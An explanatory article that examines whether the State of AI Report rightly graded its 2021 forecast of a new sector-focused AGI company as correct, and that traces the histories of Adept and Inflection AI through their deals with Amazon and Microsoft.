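# The State of AI Report's 2021 forecast of a new AGI company with a sector focus

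## What did the report predict, and was it right to mark the forecast correct?

The *State of AI Report* is a yearly slide deck on AI that the investors Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth started in 2018. Benaich is the general partner of Air Street Capital, a venture capital firm that backs AI and life science companies. Hogarth co-founded the concert service Songkick and had invested in more than 100 startups by 2021. Each edition reviews the year in research, industry and politics and ends with forecasts for the next twelve months. The next edition opens with their own marks for those forecasts. Hogarth and Benaich (2021) write in *State of AI Report* that this review is there "to keep us honest".

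The fourth edition came out on 12 October 2021 with eight forecasts. Kahn (2021), in *What's big in A.I. this year*, reported three of them in his Fortune newsletter the same day: a large company would buy one of five AI chip startups, the chip-equipment maker ASML would reach a market value of $500 billion, and the young lab Anthropic would publish a breakthrough. All three forecasts failed. Kahn left out the eighth forecast, about a company that did not yet exist.

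That company was to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match and then exceed people across all economically valuable tasks. This definition comes from the 2022 edition, as the 2021 glossary had no entry for the term. Few companies pursued AGI openly in October 2021. DeepMind, a London lab belonging to Google's parent Alphabet, had AGI as its explicit mission and had recently failed to win legal independence from Google. OpenAI had built the language model GPT-3 and sold access to it in partnership with Microsoft. Anthropic, the newest of the three, was started by senior researchers who had left OpenAI. It had raised $124 million from backers including Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz. Hogarth had also invested, as the deck disclosed. None of the three had built its plans around a single industry.

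### The wording and the grade

Hogarth and Benaich predicted that someone would start an "AGI-focused" research company that had significant backing and planned its work around a single "sector vertical", giving developer tools and life science as examples. A sector vertical is one industry or line of work that a company builds products for. A horizontal product, by contrast, is meant for users in every industry.

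The forecast sets five conditions. The company had to be new, which in practice means formed between 12 October 2021 and the next edition on 11 October 2022. It also had to aim at AGI, do research, have significant backing and focus its roadmap on one sector. Only the first condition is clearly defined. Hogarth and Benaich didn't say how much backing would count as significant, or what a company must do or say to be "AGI-focused".

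A year later, Hogarth and Benaich (2022), in *State of AI Report*, marked the forecast "Yes", the best of three grades, above "Sort of" and "No". (The report now calls these grades hit, partial and miss.) Their evidence was one sentence saying that the researchers who introduced the Transformer, the neural network design behind most large AI models, had founded Adept, a San Francisco startup "focused on AGI via software tool use automation".

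Later accounts often cite Inflection AI, along with Adept, as evidence that the forecast came true. The 2022 scorecard bases its grade on Adept alone and does not mention Inflection. Inflection appears elsewhere in that deck, in the source notes to a slide on the money AI startups raised that year. It is still worth checking, since a company the scorecard left out could also have fulfilled the forecast.

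The evidence sentence is also imprecise about who founded Adept. Eight people wrote the Transformer paper. Two of them, Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar, started Adept with David Luan, who had led Google's large-model programme. *A Human-Centric Path to AGI* (Motamedi, 2022) gives the correct number; Motamedi is a partner at Greylock, the venture firm that co-led Adept's first funding round. The imprecision doesn't affect the grade, because none of the five conditions concerns the founders' backgrounds, but those backgrounds take up about half of the very short justification.

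| Condition | Adept | Inflection AI |
|---|---|---|
| New in the window | Yes: team together from about December 2021, launch in April 2022 | Yes: founded in 2022 |
| Aimed at AGI | Yes, by its own and its investor's account | Less explicit, though the report's scorecard counts it as an AGI organisation |
| Research company | Yes: a "research and product" lab | Arguable: AI researchers building a consumer product |
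| Significant backing | Yes: $65 million | Yes: $225 million |
| Roadmap for one sector | Doubtful: any software, any knowledge worker | No: a personal assistant for anyone |

Adept easily meets the first four conditions. The Decoder's *Startup Adept shows off universal AI software control via text input* dates the start of the team's work to around December 2021, while Fortune (2024) gives 2022 as the founding year, but both dates fall inside the window. The $65 million was the smallest of four sums on the 2022 deck's funding slide, well below Anthropic's $580 million, but it came to about $7 million per person for a team of nine, which is hard to call insignificant.

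It seems fair to count Adept as meeting the AGI condition, because its founders and lead investor both presented it as a route to general intelligence at a time when labs defined that goal differently. Adept's launch release described its business as "building general intelligence", and Motamedi called its approach "the most tractable definition of, and path to, AGI". A strict reader could still fail Adept on this condition. In an interview with the trade outlet Cloud Wars, Luan distinguished general intelligence from AGI and described the former as the ability to do anything that a person can put into words. Motamedi likewise contrasted Adept with companies that want machines to outperform humans, which is part of the 2022 deck's definition of AGI.

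### Did Adept have a sector?

Adept's descriptions of itself are the main evidence against the grade. Luan said at launch that the company was training a model to use "every software tool and API" (an API lets one program control another). The examples in the release included the database service Airtable, the image editor Photoshop, the charting program Tableau, the messaging platform Twilio and software for tracking job applicants. These products have no industry in common. In *Import AI 293*, Clark (2022), who had worked with Luan at OpenAI, quoted Adept's introduction of its system as "a universal collaborator for every knowledge worker". According to Tech Brew's *Adept wants to make an AI assistant that just gets you* (2022), the goal was an assistant that a layperson could use across hundreds of tools. In his July survey of the new startups, *A wave of A.I. experts left Google, DeepMind,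 and Meta*, Kahn (2022) grouped Adept with Inflection and the language-model company Cohere as makers of assistants for a wide variety of tasks.

A reasonable defence of marking the forecast correct starts from its own example, developer tools. These are not an industry in the usual sense, because programmers work in banks, hospitals and game studios, and a company that sells to programmers sells into all of those. If developer tools count as a vertical, then a vertical can be a kind of work, and operating software is a kind of work too. It is also limited in scope, since Adept's model would act inside computer programs but would not drive a car or run a laboratory. The technology was also close to developer tools, since Motamedi described it as a combination of Transformer models and program synthesis, the automatic writing of code to meet a stated goal.

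Adept's first demonstration was narrower than its slogans. Kahn described a user typing requests to software connected to a database. The user asked for the name and population of every country, then for a bar chart, then for only the six largest countries, and finally for a more readable horizontal axis. The software tilted the labels, although nobody had told it how to fix them. This is all ordinary data analysis, which a sympathetic grader could treat as the sector Adept had chosen to start in.

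Another argument for marking the forecast correct is that Hogarth and Benaich may have meant the next AGI company would work towards general intelligence through a practical product, which Adept planned to do. Parmar told Kahn that she valued having research and product together, which she had not found at Google, and that Adept would have a basic product with customers within months. Motamedi thought the next phase of AI would come from products that people already use and that "contain the seeds of generality".

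But the forecast specified a roadmap focused on one sector, as well as a product, and Adept planned to expand beyond any single sector. Luan described the database demonstration as the start of teaching the software to "climb the ladder of abstraction", and he eventually wanted a "universal teammate" that would take on whatever a person might ask of a colleague. The comparison with developer tools fails for the same reason, because developers share one job, whereas the people who use software at work include nearly everyone with a desk. If "sector vertical" were read broadly enough to include Adept, it would exclude very few software companies. Even the State of AI Report's evidence sentence doesn't identify a sector, because automating the use of software tools is a method of getting to AGI rather than an industry.

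The State of AI Report has a middle grade for cases like this. Its current rules define a partial as a forecast that was right in direction but failed a specific condition. The 2022 scorecard did not include that definition, so it would be unfair to hold Hogarth and Benaich to its exact wording, but they already had a middle grade and used it. In 2021 they gave "Sort of" to a forecast that a major corporate AI lab would shut down, because Alibaba's lab had fizzled out in a reorganisation. In the 2022 deck, they gave it to an older forecast about Facebook and 3D computer vision, on the slide after the Adept grade.

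The authors have marked other forecasts down for missing a single condition. The current scorecard, the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027*, gives a partial to a 2019 forecast of at least five new quantum machine learning startups because only about four appeared. It also gives a partial to a 2022 forecast that Nvidia would announce a strategic relationship with an AGI-focused organisation, because Nvidia had invested in several such organisations "rather than one". By that standard, Adept should have earned the 2021 forecast a "Sort of".

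### Other companies in the window

If another company met all five conditions, the forecast would still have come true, even though the evidence given for it was wrong. Isomorphic Labs is the best candidate on the sector condition. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of DeepMind, announced it in early November 2021, about three weeks after the forecast. Fortune (2021) reported that it would build on AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, to design drugs. Life science was one of the forecast's two example sectors, and the company had backing from its parent, Alphabet.

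The company's founding date is less clear. Companies House's *Company Overview for ISOMORPHIC LABS LIMITED (13223825)*, an entry in the British company register, lists officers appointed on 24 February 2021, almost eight months before the forecast. In a later announcement, Isomorphic Labs said it was established in November. Companies are often registered before they start work, so the public launch is probably the fairer date to use.

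The AGI condition is a bigger obstacle. In the founding statement of Isomorphic Labs (2021), Hassabis said the company aimed to rethink drug discovery and, eventually, to model some of the fundamental mechanisms of life. He described general-purpose learning systems as something DeepMind had spent a decade developing and could now apply to real problems. Building AGI was not among the new company's goals. Isomorphic could be called the applied arm of an AGI lab, since Hassabis also ran DeepMind, but DeepMind was more than ten years old and the forecast was for a new AGI company.

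Keen Technologies, by contrast, was aiming for AGI itself and had no sector focus. John Carmack, the former chief technology officer of the virtual reality company Oculus, raised $20 million for it in August 2022, about seven weeks before the forecast window closed. Dallas Innovates' *Legendary Dallas Innovator John Carmack Raises $20M for Artificial General Intelligence Startup* (2022) described it as a new startup focused on AGI, and Carmack later wrote that he was "all in" on building AGI. Amii's *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (2023) lists the venture firm Sequoia Capital among the investors. The $20 million was less than a third of what Adept had raised, but the forecast's wording gives no way to decide whether that is too little.

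The coding startup Magic, also founded in 2022, fits the developer-tools example better than any of these, but its large funding rounds came after the forecast period ended. No company clearly met all five conditions in time.

### How surprising was it?

Without the sector condition, the forecast is only that some well-known AI researchers would raise a lot of money within a year to start another AGI company. Anthropic's founders had just done that. Money was also plentiful. The 2021 deck reported 182 AI companies valued at $1 billion or more, and rounds above €250 million made up 48% of that year's investment in AI startups. By the time Adept launched, new companies of this kind were common enough that Clark opened his item on it with "Here comes another AI startup". The 2022 deck also described researchers leaving DeepMind and OpenAI to found companies in AGI, biotech, robotics and several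 other fields.

The sector focus was the part of the forecast most likely to be wrong, and Adept's fit with it is the weakest part of the case for marking the forecast correct. Predicting a big new AGI company deserves some credit, particularly since Adept's team seems to have formed only after the report was published, but less than predicting one that would choose a sector such as drug discovery and stay in it.

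The State of AI Report's authors say that each forecast has "a named event, a threshold, a deadline", and that most concern events with a low base rate. The eighth forecast of 2021 had a deadline and a type of event, but no threshold. Outsiders do not seem to have considered the report's forecasts generally unlikely to come true. In *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true* (2020), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, 31 people estimated how many of the previous edition's eight forecasts the authors would mark as true. The median answer was about four, and the authors marked five. Those estimates cover the whole set and presumably allow for some generous marking, so they do not give the odds of any single forecast.

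### The grade in the report's record

The State of AI Report marked four of its 2021 forecasts correct and four incorrect. Of the eight sets of forecasts it has graded so far, this is the only one with none marked partly correct, which is strange, because the AGI forecast and two of the other three marked correct were near misses.

One of the report's forecasts was that small image-recognition models, combining Transformers with an older design, would match the best accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark with a tenth of the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The record was 90.88%, held by a model with 2.44 billion parameters. Hogarth and Benaich cited Google's MaxViT, which reached 89.53% with 475 million. MaxViT therefore fell short of the record and used about a fifth of the parameters, not a tenth. They wrote that it had "almost matched" the target and marked the forecast "Yes".

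The second forecast was that Transformers would take over the learning of world models (internal simulations of an environment), and that agents trained on these models by trial and error would beat humans in large and rich games. The report again marked the forecast "Yes". It cited DeepMind's Gato as progress "in this direction", while noting that DeepMind had not trained it by trial and error. It also cited a University of Geneva model that could solve tasks in Atari games, which are neither large nor rich by modern standards.

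Regrading these two forecasts and the one about the AGI company as partials would lower the 2021 score from 50% to about 31%, counting each partial as half a hit. The full record would change little. Through the 2026 edition, the authors had graded 69 forecasts as 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses, a score of 48% on hits alone and 57% with half credit for partials. Changing only the Adept grade to a partial would lower the 57% by less than one percentage point.

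The authors acknowledge that they mark their own forecasts and advise readers to be suspicious of those marked partially correct. For 2021, the forecasts marked as hits deserve more suspicion. The scorecard has listed the Adept forecast as a hit since 2022, and the current version gives slightly shorter evidence, which again credits "Transformer authors" with founding the company. The authors do not seem especially proud of this forecast, though. The State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* presents eleven of their strongest forecasts, including one marked only partially correct, but leaves out the new AGI company.

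## What did Adept set out to build, and what became of it?

David Luan, Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar started Adept because they had found that models like GPT-3 could write great prose but could not take actions in software, according to the company's launch release of 26 April 2022. At Google, the three had trained larger and larger Transformers, hoping to build one model that could serve every use of machine learning. Luan, who had been head of engineering at OpenAI before joining Google, became chief executive. Vaswani was chief scientist and Parmar chief technology officer. Four other co-founders, Augustus Odena, Maxwell Nye, Erich Elsen and Kelsey Szot, stayed with Luan until the company broke up.

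### Why software looked like a route to general intelligence

Adept's *ACT-1* (2022), which announced the company's first model, equates general intelligence with the ability to do anything a person can do at a computer. This standard leaves out physical work, and it is less demanding than the State of AI Report's definition of AGI because a machine only has to match people. But it gives engineers a concrete goal, since anyone can check whether a model has completed a task such as filing an expense report.

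The founders and their investor Greylock had several reasons to think the goal was within reach. Vaswani told Tech Brew that GPT-3 had shown that one model could acquire many general capabilities, which Adept could then direct towards the software people already use. Motamedi pointed out that software companies had spent decades building APIs, so there was already a set of controls for a model to learn. Parmar argued that people repeat the same actions in the same tools, and that the right result of such an action is easier to define than the right reply from a chatbot.

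Adept planned to train its models with reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) and with material that teaches people to use software, such as tutorials, videos and message boards. Users of a test version would then correct the models. Because many people want similar things from their software, the models would get the most practice on the most common requests.

Tech Brew's main objection was that such an assistant needs common sense. Vaswani said that current models had some. Others in the field disputed this, and the linguist Emily Bender had described language models as doing pattern recognition. In one of Vaswani's examples, a user asks the assistant to arrange a film with friends, so it has to read their calendars, pick a cinema that suits everyone, buy the tickets and email the group. A mistake here could waste somebody's money, which is worse than the bad paragraph a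 chatbot would produce.

Vaswani wanted the models to be "extremely general" within three or four years and, ideally, used by millions of people. Adept hoped to have its first customers within a year. Clark was more reserved and called the company "one bet" on how to make large models useful.

### How ACT-1 worked

Adept announced ACT-1, short for Action Transformer, on 14 September 2022, four weeks before the forecast window closed. It was a large Transformer connected to the Chrome browser through an extension, and it worked in a loop:

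1. The user types a request in ordinary words.
2. The extension converts the visible part of the web page into a custom "rendering", which Adept designed to work across different websites. This is the model's observation.
3. The model picks an interface element on the page, such as a button or a text field, and clicks, types or scrolls.
4. The page changes, the extension produces a new observation, and the model chooses again until it has met the request.

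The Decoder described a demonstration in which a user asked ACT-1 for a house in Houston for a family of four, with a budget of $600,000. The first observation would have been a page on a property site with a search box. After ACT-1 typed in a search, the results page became the next observation, and the model could use the controls there to narrow the list. The request didn't specify a number of bedrooms, so ACT-1 had to infer what a family of four would need. It kept adjusting the search until a suitable house appeared.

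Other demonstrations covered longer tasks. ACT-1 found a refrigerator for under $1,000 on Craigslist and wrote to the seller through Gmail. Given a one-sentence instruction, it carried out a task in the sales program Salesforce that would ordinarily take more than ten clicks. It also entered the wrong formula in a spreadsheet column, then corrected it after one hint from the user.

These videos showed that ACT-1 could complete such tasks, but not how often. Adept had sped them up, and the announcement gave no accuracy figures. Accuracy matters because errors accumulate over a task's steps. If a model gets each step right with probability *p* and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes a task of *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. A ten-step task succeeds only about 60% of the time at 95% accuracy per step, and about 90% of the time at 99%. A model can therefore look impressive in a chosen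 recording and still be too unreliable for office work. Adept promised a much more detailed technical post, but the list of announcements on its website shows none about ACT-1 between then and January 2024.

### From page elements to pixels

ACT-1 relied on a description of the page's elements, which a browser can supply but many other programs don't. Towards AI's *Meet Fuyu-8B* explains that much business software lacks comprehensive APIs, so an agent has to use the buttons and menus on the screen. Useful information also appears in charts, slides and PDFs. This weakened the argument based on APIs that Motamedi had made at the launch, and meant Adept needed a model that could read a screen.

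In October 2023 the company released Fuyu-8B, a small version of the model behind its product. Many models that handle both pictures and text have a separate image encoder that processes the picture first. Adept's *Fuyu-8B Model Card* describes a simpler design without one. The model cuts a picture into patches and multiplies the pixel values *x* of each patch by a learned matrix *W*. The resulting vector *Wx* enters the first layer of the Transformer, where the vector for a piece of text would otherwise go. The patches go in row by row, from left to right, with a special marker at the end of each row, and the Transformer then processes them like a sequence of text.

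The end-of-row marker indicates how wide the picture is, so Fuyu can take images of any size and shape. This suits screens, which range from tall phone displays to wide monitors and are full of small text. Shrinking a spreadsheet to a fixed square could make its numbers unreadable.

Fuyu-8B scored lower than some other models on ordinary image tests. On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, it scored 74.2, against 80 for the somewhat larger LLaVA 1.5 and 86.1 for Google's 55-billion-parameter PaLI-X. Adept said these tests were not the model's focus, and released it for research only.

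A larger version, Fuyu-Heavy, followed in January 2024. Adept (2024) called it the third most capable multimodal model in the world, behind OpenAI's GPT-4V and Google's Gemini Ultra, which it said were 10 to 20 times bigger. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions that combine text and images, Fuyu-Heavy scored 48.3, just ahead of Gemini Pro at 47.9 and well behind Gemini Ultra at 59.4. That is a strong result for a startup of Adept's size. Adept thought the model's best feature was its understanding of software interfaces, which it illustrated with a video. It said it tested its models internally as agents, but the announcement did not report how often Fuyu-Heavy completed a task in real software, so customers still had no such figure sixteen months after ACT-1.

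### Money without customers

By then Adept had lost two of its three best-known founders. *AI startup Adept has been in talks with Microsoft, sources say* (Garfinkle and Goldman, 2024) reports that Vaswani and Parmar left in late 2022 and started Essential AI, which pursued a similar idea. Both had co-written the Transformer paper, and their presence at Adept had helped to justify the forecast's "Yes" only weeks or months earlier.

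Investors still backed Adept after they left. On 14 March 2023 Adept (2023) announced $350 million in new capital, led by the venture firm General Catalyst and co-led by Spark Capital. Forbes reported a valuation of at least $1 billion. Microsoft, Nvidia and the venture arms of Atlassian and Workday also invested. Microsoft, Atlassian and Workday make workplace software, the kind of program Adept's agent was supposed to operate.

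Adept's market had also narrowed. In May 2022 the founders described a one-size-fits-all assistant sold directly to consumers. They contrasted it with robotic process automation, in which a firm pays a supplier to automate the firm's documented routines. By January 2024 Adept was preparing Fuyu-Heavy for an "enterprise product", although it still aimed at knowledge workers in every industry.

Garfinkle and Goldman wrote that Adept struggled to win major customers, and Reuters' *FTC seeking details on Amazon deal with AI startup Adept, source says* reported that it had released some open-source models but "failed to launch successful commercial products". In May 2024 The Information reported that Adept was considering a sale or a partnership with companies including Meta. On 18 June, Garfinkle and Goldman reported talks with Microsoft, and two of their sources said that Adept had signed a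 term sheet. Microsoft replied that it had "zero intent to purchase the company in whole or in part". This was compatible with the talks, because a deal like the one Adept made with Amazon ten days later does not involve buying the company.

### The Amazon deal

On 28 June 2024, Luan and the four remaining co-founders moved to Amazon with most of their staff. GeekWire, a technology news site, published the memo in which Rohit Prasad, then head of Amazon's AGI group, welcomed them. Luan would run a team called AGI Autonomy. Amazon also took a non-exclusive licence to Adept's agent technology, its multimodal models and a few datasets.

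In this kind of license-and-hire deal, the buyer gets the startup's people and the right to use its technology, while the startup remains a legal entity with the same owners. Semafor's *Investors in Adept AI will be paid back* (2024) reported that the co-founders arranged to repay investors out of Amazon's funds, rather than Amazon paying them directly, because they did not want their backers to lose money. Luan oversaw the process. Investors would get back roughly the $414 million they had put in, and the remaining company would receive about $25 million.

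Those sums total about $439 million. Amazon may have paid less if Adept also returned some unspent cash. Either way, the investors got back what they had invested in a company they had recently valued at $1 billion.

Reports differ on how many people stayed at Adept. Semafor said about a third of the staff did, which agrees with the "close to 66%" reported to have left for Amazon. Amazon told GeekWire that around 20 people would remain, while LinkedIn listed about 100 employees. These figures are consistent if Adept employed about 60 people, which is quite possible because LinkedIn counts are often out of date.

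Adept explained that building both general intelligence and a business product "would've required spending significant attention on fundraising for our foundation models". From then on it would build agent products on the models it already had. This explanation is plausible, because the two models Adept ranked above Fuyu-Heavy were far larger and came from much richer organisations. But Adept didn't mention its lack of customers. A company with growing sales would have found it easier to raise money, and Adept had raised $350 million only 15 months before.

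Semafor's Reed Albergotti argued that Amazon wanted only the people. He thought Amazon could have just hired them, but that researchers who may want to found another company cannot leave their investors with nothing, and the payment solved that problem. Amazon likewise said it had no interest in owning Adept's business and technology. Prasad's memo casts some doubt on this, because he told employees that the licensed technology would "accelerate our roadmap" for agents that automate software.

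Zach Brock, Adept's head of engineering, became its chief executive, and Tim Weingarten stayed on as head of product. It is unclear whether the company is still operating in late 2026.

### The antitrust questions

The deal's structure also had a legal advantage. US companies must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department of mergers above a certain size, which is $133.9 million for 2026 according to Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). Amazon probably paid well over that, but hiring people and licensing software may not count as an acquisition that requires notice.

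Three US senators, Ron Wyden, Peter Welch and Elizabeth Warren, objected within two weeks. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Wyden (2024), they called the deal a "reverse acqui-hire", meaning that Amazon had effectively acquired the company by hiring its employees. They also saw a conflict of interest, because Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic, which competed with Adept in building large general-purpose models. They asked the FTC to investigate. Reuters reported that month that the agency had asked Amazon for details in an informal inquiry, which need not lead to an official investigation.

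It does not seem to have led to a public case against Amazon. In January 2026, a year and a half later, the FTC's new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency was "beginning to examine these acqui-hires" (Bloomberg, *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says*, 2026). Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) wrote to the agencies again in February, this time about newer deals by other companies. In June, the FTC was still studying whether its existing powers were sufficient, according to MLex (2026).

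Snyder (2026), in *The 2023 Merger Guidelines and High-Tech Merger Enforcement*, found that the agencies had filed no case to block any of 41 transactions by Amazon and four other technology companies between January 2024 and June 2026. He argues this is because the agencies' newer theories concern harm that may appear only years later, while a court wants evidence at the time of the deal.

A September 2026 article published by the National Association of Attorneys General argues that US merger law can protect competition that has not yet developed, and that regulators should ask what a startup can still do after a deal like Amazon's with Adept. Adept kept about 20 people and gave up its pursuit of general intelligence, which suggests a loss of competition. But the same article cites a Supreme Court decision, *United States v. General Dynamics*, that let companies defend a merger by showing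 that the acquired firm had little future strength as a competitor. Amazon could have pointed to Adept's weak sales and need for money. A regulator would have had to show that Adept was likely to become a serious rival if left alone, and its record by mid-2024 gave little support for that.

### Nova Act and the end of the San Francisco lab

Amazon gave Luan's group a more prominent role in December 2024, when it set up the AGI Lab in San Francisco with several dozen people from Adept. The lab's first major release was Nova Act, a model and a set of developer tools for building agents that carry out tasks in a web browser. Amazon introduced it in March 2025 and made it generally available through its cloud business that December.

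Nova Act was in many ways the product Adept had been trying to sell. According to CRN's *Amazon AI Lab Head, Nova Act Creator And Former OpenAI Exec Departs*, Luan wrote that his team had "scaled up the agent training recipes we invented at Adept" and added new research on reinforcement learning. He named the car-rental company Hertz, the password manager 1Password and Amazon's own shopping site as users. Adept had not managed to win major customers, and Amazon's existing relationships with businesses presumably helped Nova Act to win some.

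The team soon broke up. Elsen left after four months for the data company Databricks. Odena and Nye each left after about a year and joined Meta. When Luan announced his exit in February 2026, GeekWire found that Szot was the only one of the five co-founders still at Amazon. Luan said he was leaving "to cook up something new" and that, with AGI so close, he wanted to spend all his time teaching AI systems new capabilities. He did not name a company.

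Five months later, on 22 July 2026, Amazon cut jobs in its AGI organisation. Reuters reported the cuts that day and quoted a spokesman who said the company was "sharpening our focus" on what mattered most to customers (Bensinger, 2026, *Amazon cuts jobs in its artificial general intelligence group*). The Information then reported that the San Francisco lab was closing, and Amazon confirmed the site's closure to GeekWire the same week. The lab had lasted about 19 months and had about 80 people at its peak.

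Nova Act remained on sale after the lab closed, and Amazon told GeekWire that its research on the most capable models would continue under Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley professor who had joined through a similar deal with the robotics startup Covariant. The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab* interpreted the closure as a retreat from the race to build such models, which seems too strong.

### Do Adept's people and technology drive computer use everywhere?

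In his farewell post, Luan wrote that Adept's "tech/people now drive computer-use efforts at every major lab". Computer use is now the common name for operating software by clicking, typing and scrolling, as ACT-1 did.

The claim is well supported for Amazon, where former Adept staff built Nova Act using methods from Adept. The evidence is weaker for Meta, where two of the co-founders are research scientists but aren't shown to work on computer use, let alone lead it. None of the five co-founders who joined Amazon is known to have later joined OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. More than a dozen of the Adept employees hired by Amazon had left Amazon's lab by July 2026, and some may have joined those companies. Adept's technology could also have spread because Amazon's licence was non-exclusive and outside researchers could study Fuyu-8B.

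Benchmark results can't settle whether Luan is right about "every major lab". He noted that Nova Act had reached the top of REALBench, a leaderboard for AI agents. That is evidence that his team had built a competitive agent by early 2026, but a February ranking is weak evidence of which agents are best in December. A high score for another lab's agent also doesn't show who built it or where its methods came from. To support his claim, Luan would need to show that former Adept staff lead the work on agents at each lab, or that the labs use techniques Adept developed first.

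It is easier to accept the weaker claim that Adept was early. In 2022 it bet that large models would become more useful once they could operate ordinary software, and by 2026 the biggest AI companies were working on the same thing. Several teams could have reached that idea independently, since anyone using GPT-3 could see that it wrote instructions it could not carry out.

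## What did Inflection AI set out to build, and what became of it?

Inflection AI introduced itself on 8 March 2022, seven weeks before Adept. Both companies wanted people to be able to direct computers in ordinary language, but Inflection wanted to build an assistant for a person's whole life rather than for office work, which was Adept's aim.

DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman became Inflection's chief executive, and former DeepMind researcher Karén Simonyan became chief scientist. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman took a board seat. Suleyman had joined Hoffman at the venture firm Greylock that January, according to Turing Post. Greylock, which also backed Adept, incubated Inflection.

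The Decoder (2022) reported from a regulatory filing that Inflection had raised $225 million by May. The company had also hired researchers from Meta and Google Brain. NBC Connecticut reported that it was still unclear what the products would look like, what they would cost or who would use them. Investors had put in more than three times Adept's first round, based on the founders and a general idea.

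### Was AGI the goal?

Inflection presented itself as a maker of personal AI. The launch post on Greylock's website described "an AI-first consumer products company". A year later, *An Inflection point* (Suleyman, Hoffman and Simonyan, 2023) promised everyone a "supportive and empathetic personal AI" that would help them learn, plan and get things done. Suleyman told Fortune (2023) that a personal digital assistant was the ultimate goal. Such an assistant could be very useful without matching people at every kind of economically valuable work. Suleyman also preferred a nearer target than AGI. He called it "artificial capable intelligence", meaning a system that can pursue complicated goals with little supervision.

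At least one other company saw Inflection as an AGI lab. *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), the decision by Britain's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, on the deal that ended Inflection's first phase, describes internal documents from a company whose name the regulator withheld. A few of the documents, from late 2022 to mid-2023, referred to Inflection as a potential competitor in AGI. Later ones tended to stress the differences between the two firms. The earlier documents support listing Inflection among the new AGI companies, but they don't establish what its founders intended.

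### Pi

Inflection released its free chatbot, Pi, in May 2023. The name stands for "personal intelligence", and the company wanted Pi to act as a teacher, coach, confidante and sounding board.

ChatGPT could already hold a conversation, so Pi differed mainly in manner. In a demonstration described in *Inflection AI, Startup From Ex-DeepMind Leaders, Launches Pi*, Suleyman told Pi that he had hurt himself at the gym and was worried about a presentation. Pi offered sympathy and asked what the presentation was about. When he said it was about Pi, the chatbot asked whether he was pulling its "non-existent leg".

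Inflection produced this style through fine-tuning, a second stage of training that adjusts how an already trained language model behaves. The company called the result emotional intelligence, or EQ. In a podcast for Greylock, Inflection's founders described Pi as a non-judgmental listener that could help people work through their thoughts and feelings.

Pi was less advanced as an assistant. It could talk with a user about a difficult week, but tasks such as booking a holiday were still only planned. Fortune noted that Adept and others were already working on business assistants that could carry out instructions on a computer, and that ChatGPT could do some of this when connected to other software.

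### The models and the cluster

In June 2023 Inflection raised another $1.3 billion from Microsoft, Nvidia and others, at a valuation of about $4 billion. This brought its total funding to $1.525 billion. It planned a cluster of 22,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the leading AI processor at the time, with Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave.

Inflection trained its own foundation models and published these figures for them. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from mathematics to law.

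| Model | Announced | Training computation | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection-1 | June 2023 | No more than Google's largest PaLM model | 72.7% |
| Inflection-2 | November 2023 | About 10²⁵ operations, on 5,000 H100s | 79.6% |
| Inflection-2.5 | March 2024 | 40% of GPT-4's | 85.5% |

Inflection reported that the last of these reached 94% of GPT-4's average performance on the tests Inflection chose. This was impressive for a two-year-old company, particularly given how little computation it used. But GPT-4 was a year old by then, and one competitor told the CMA that Inflection had released only limited results and that newer models had since matched or beaten them.

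Inflection announced the model on 7 March 2024. The CMA's decision cites a letter of intent between Inflection and Microsoft dated 1 March, so the founders were already arranging their exit when they published their best results.

### Why this did not become a business

Pi passed one million daily users that month, according to Section's *Pi had a million users. So why did Inflection just implode* (2024). The CMA ranked it only tenth among 14 chatbots by British web visits in February 2024, with less than 5% of those visits, while ChatGPT had 60–70%. Pi's visits barely grew between January and April, when many competitors were growing quickly. The data left out mobile apps, so they may understate Pi's use, but the CMA also collected monthly user counts and concluded that Pi had not been gaining on its rivals.

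Each reply from a free chatbot costs its owner money because it uses expensive chips. Microsoft told the CMA that subscriptions were unlikely to pay for Inflection's model development, since Pi had too few users. Better models could have helped by drawing people away from ChatGPT, but Inflection's model was slightly behind GPT-4, so most people had little reason to switch.

Pi's emotional intelligence was supposed to set it apart. Competitors told the CMA it was one feature among several, alongside accuracy, speed and price, and some thought other chatbots had it too. There was no objective way to measure it, so Inflection could not prove a lead. The CMA thought rivals could easily copy many of the features Inflection was developing if consumers came to value them.

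Inflection had begun planning an "AI studio" to adapt its models for business customers. Microsoft described Pi and the studio as inseparable, with Pi demonstrating the technology and business sales paying for it. But the studio was at an early stage, and none of the potential customers the CMA heard from had found a feature that made Inflection's model more attractive than established ones.

The CMA published an account from an unnamed source that the Microsoft deal let the team continue with consumer AI on Microsoft's budget while the remaining company turned to businesses. Hoffman wrote on the day of the announcement that all of Inflection's investors would have a good outcome. Both accounts imply that the founders did not expect Pi to cover the company's spending soon. The difficulty was that the next, larger model would have needed still more money, and Pi gave investors little evidence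 of future income. A simple shortage of capital is hard to blame, because the founders had already raised over $1.5 billion.

### The Microsoft deal

Microsoft announced on 19 March 2024 that it had hired Suleyman to run a new division, Microsoft AI, with Simonyan as its chief scientist. According to VentureBeat, about 70 colleagues went with them, almost the whole team. Hoffman stayed with Inflection. Microsoft's deal with Inflection combined a license with hiring, like Amazon's deal with Adept three months later.

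Microsoft reportedly paid $650 million. *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, attributes roughly $30 million of this to Inflection's waiver of any legal claims over the hiring. Most of the rest paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology. Microsoft also increased an existing line of credit and lent Inflection some of its former engineers for a transition period.

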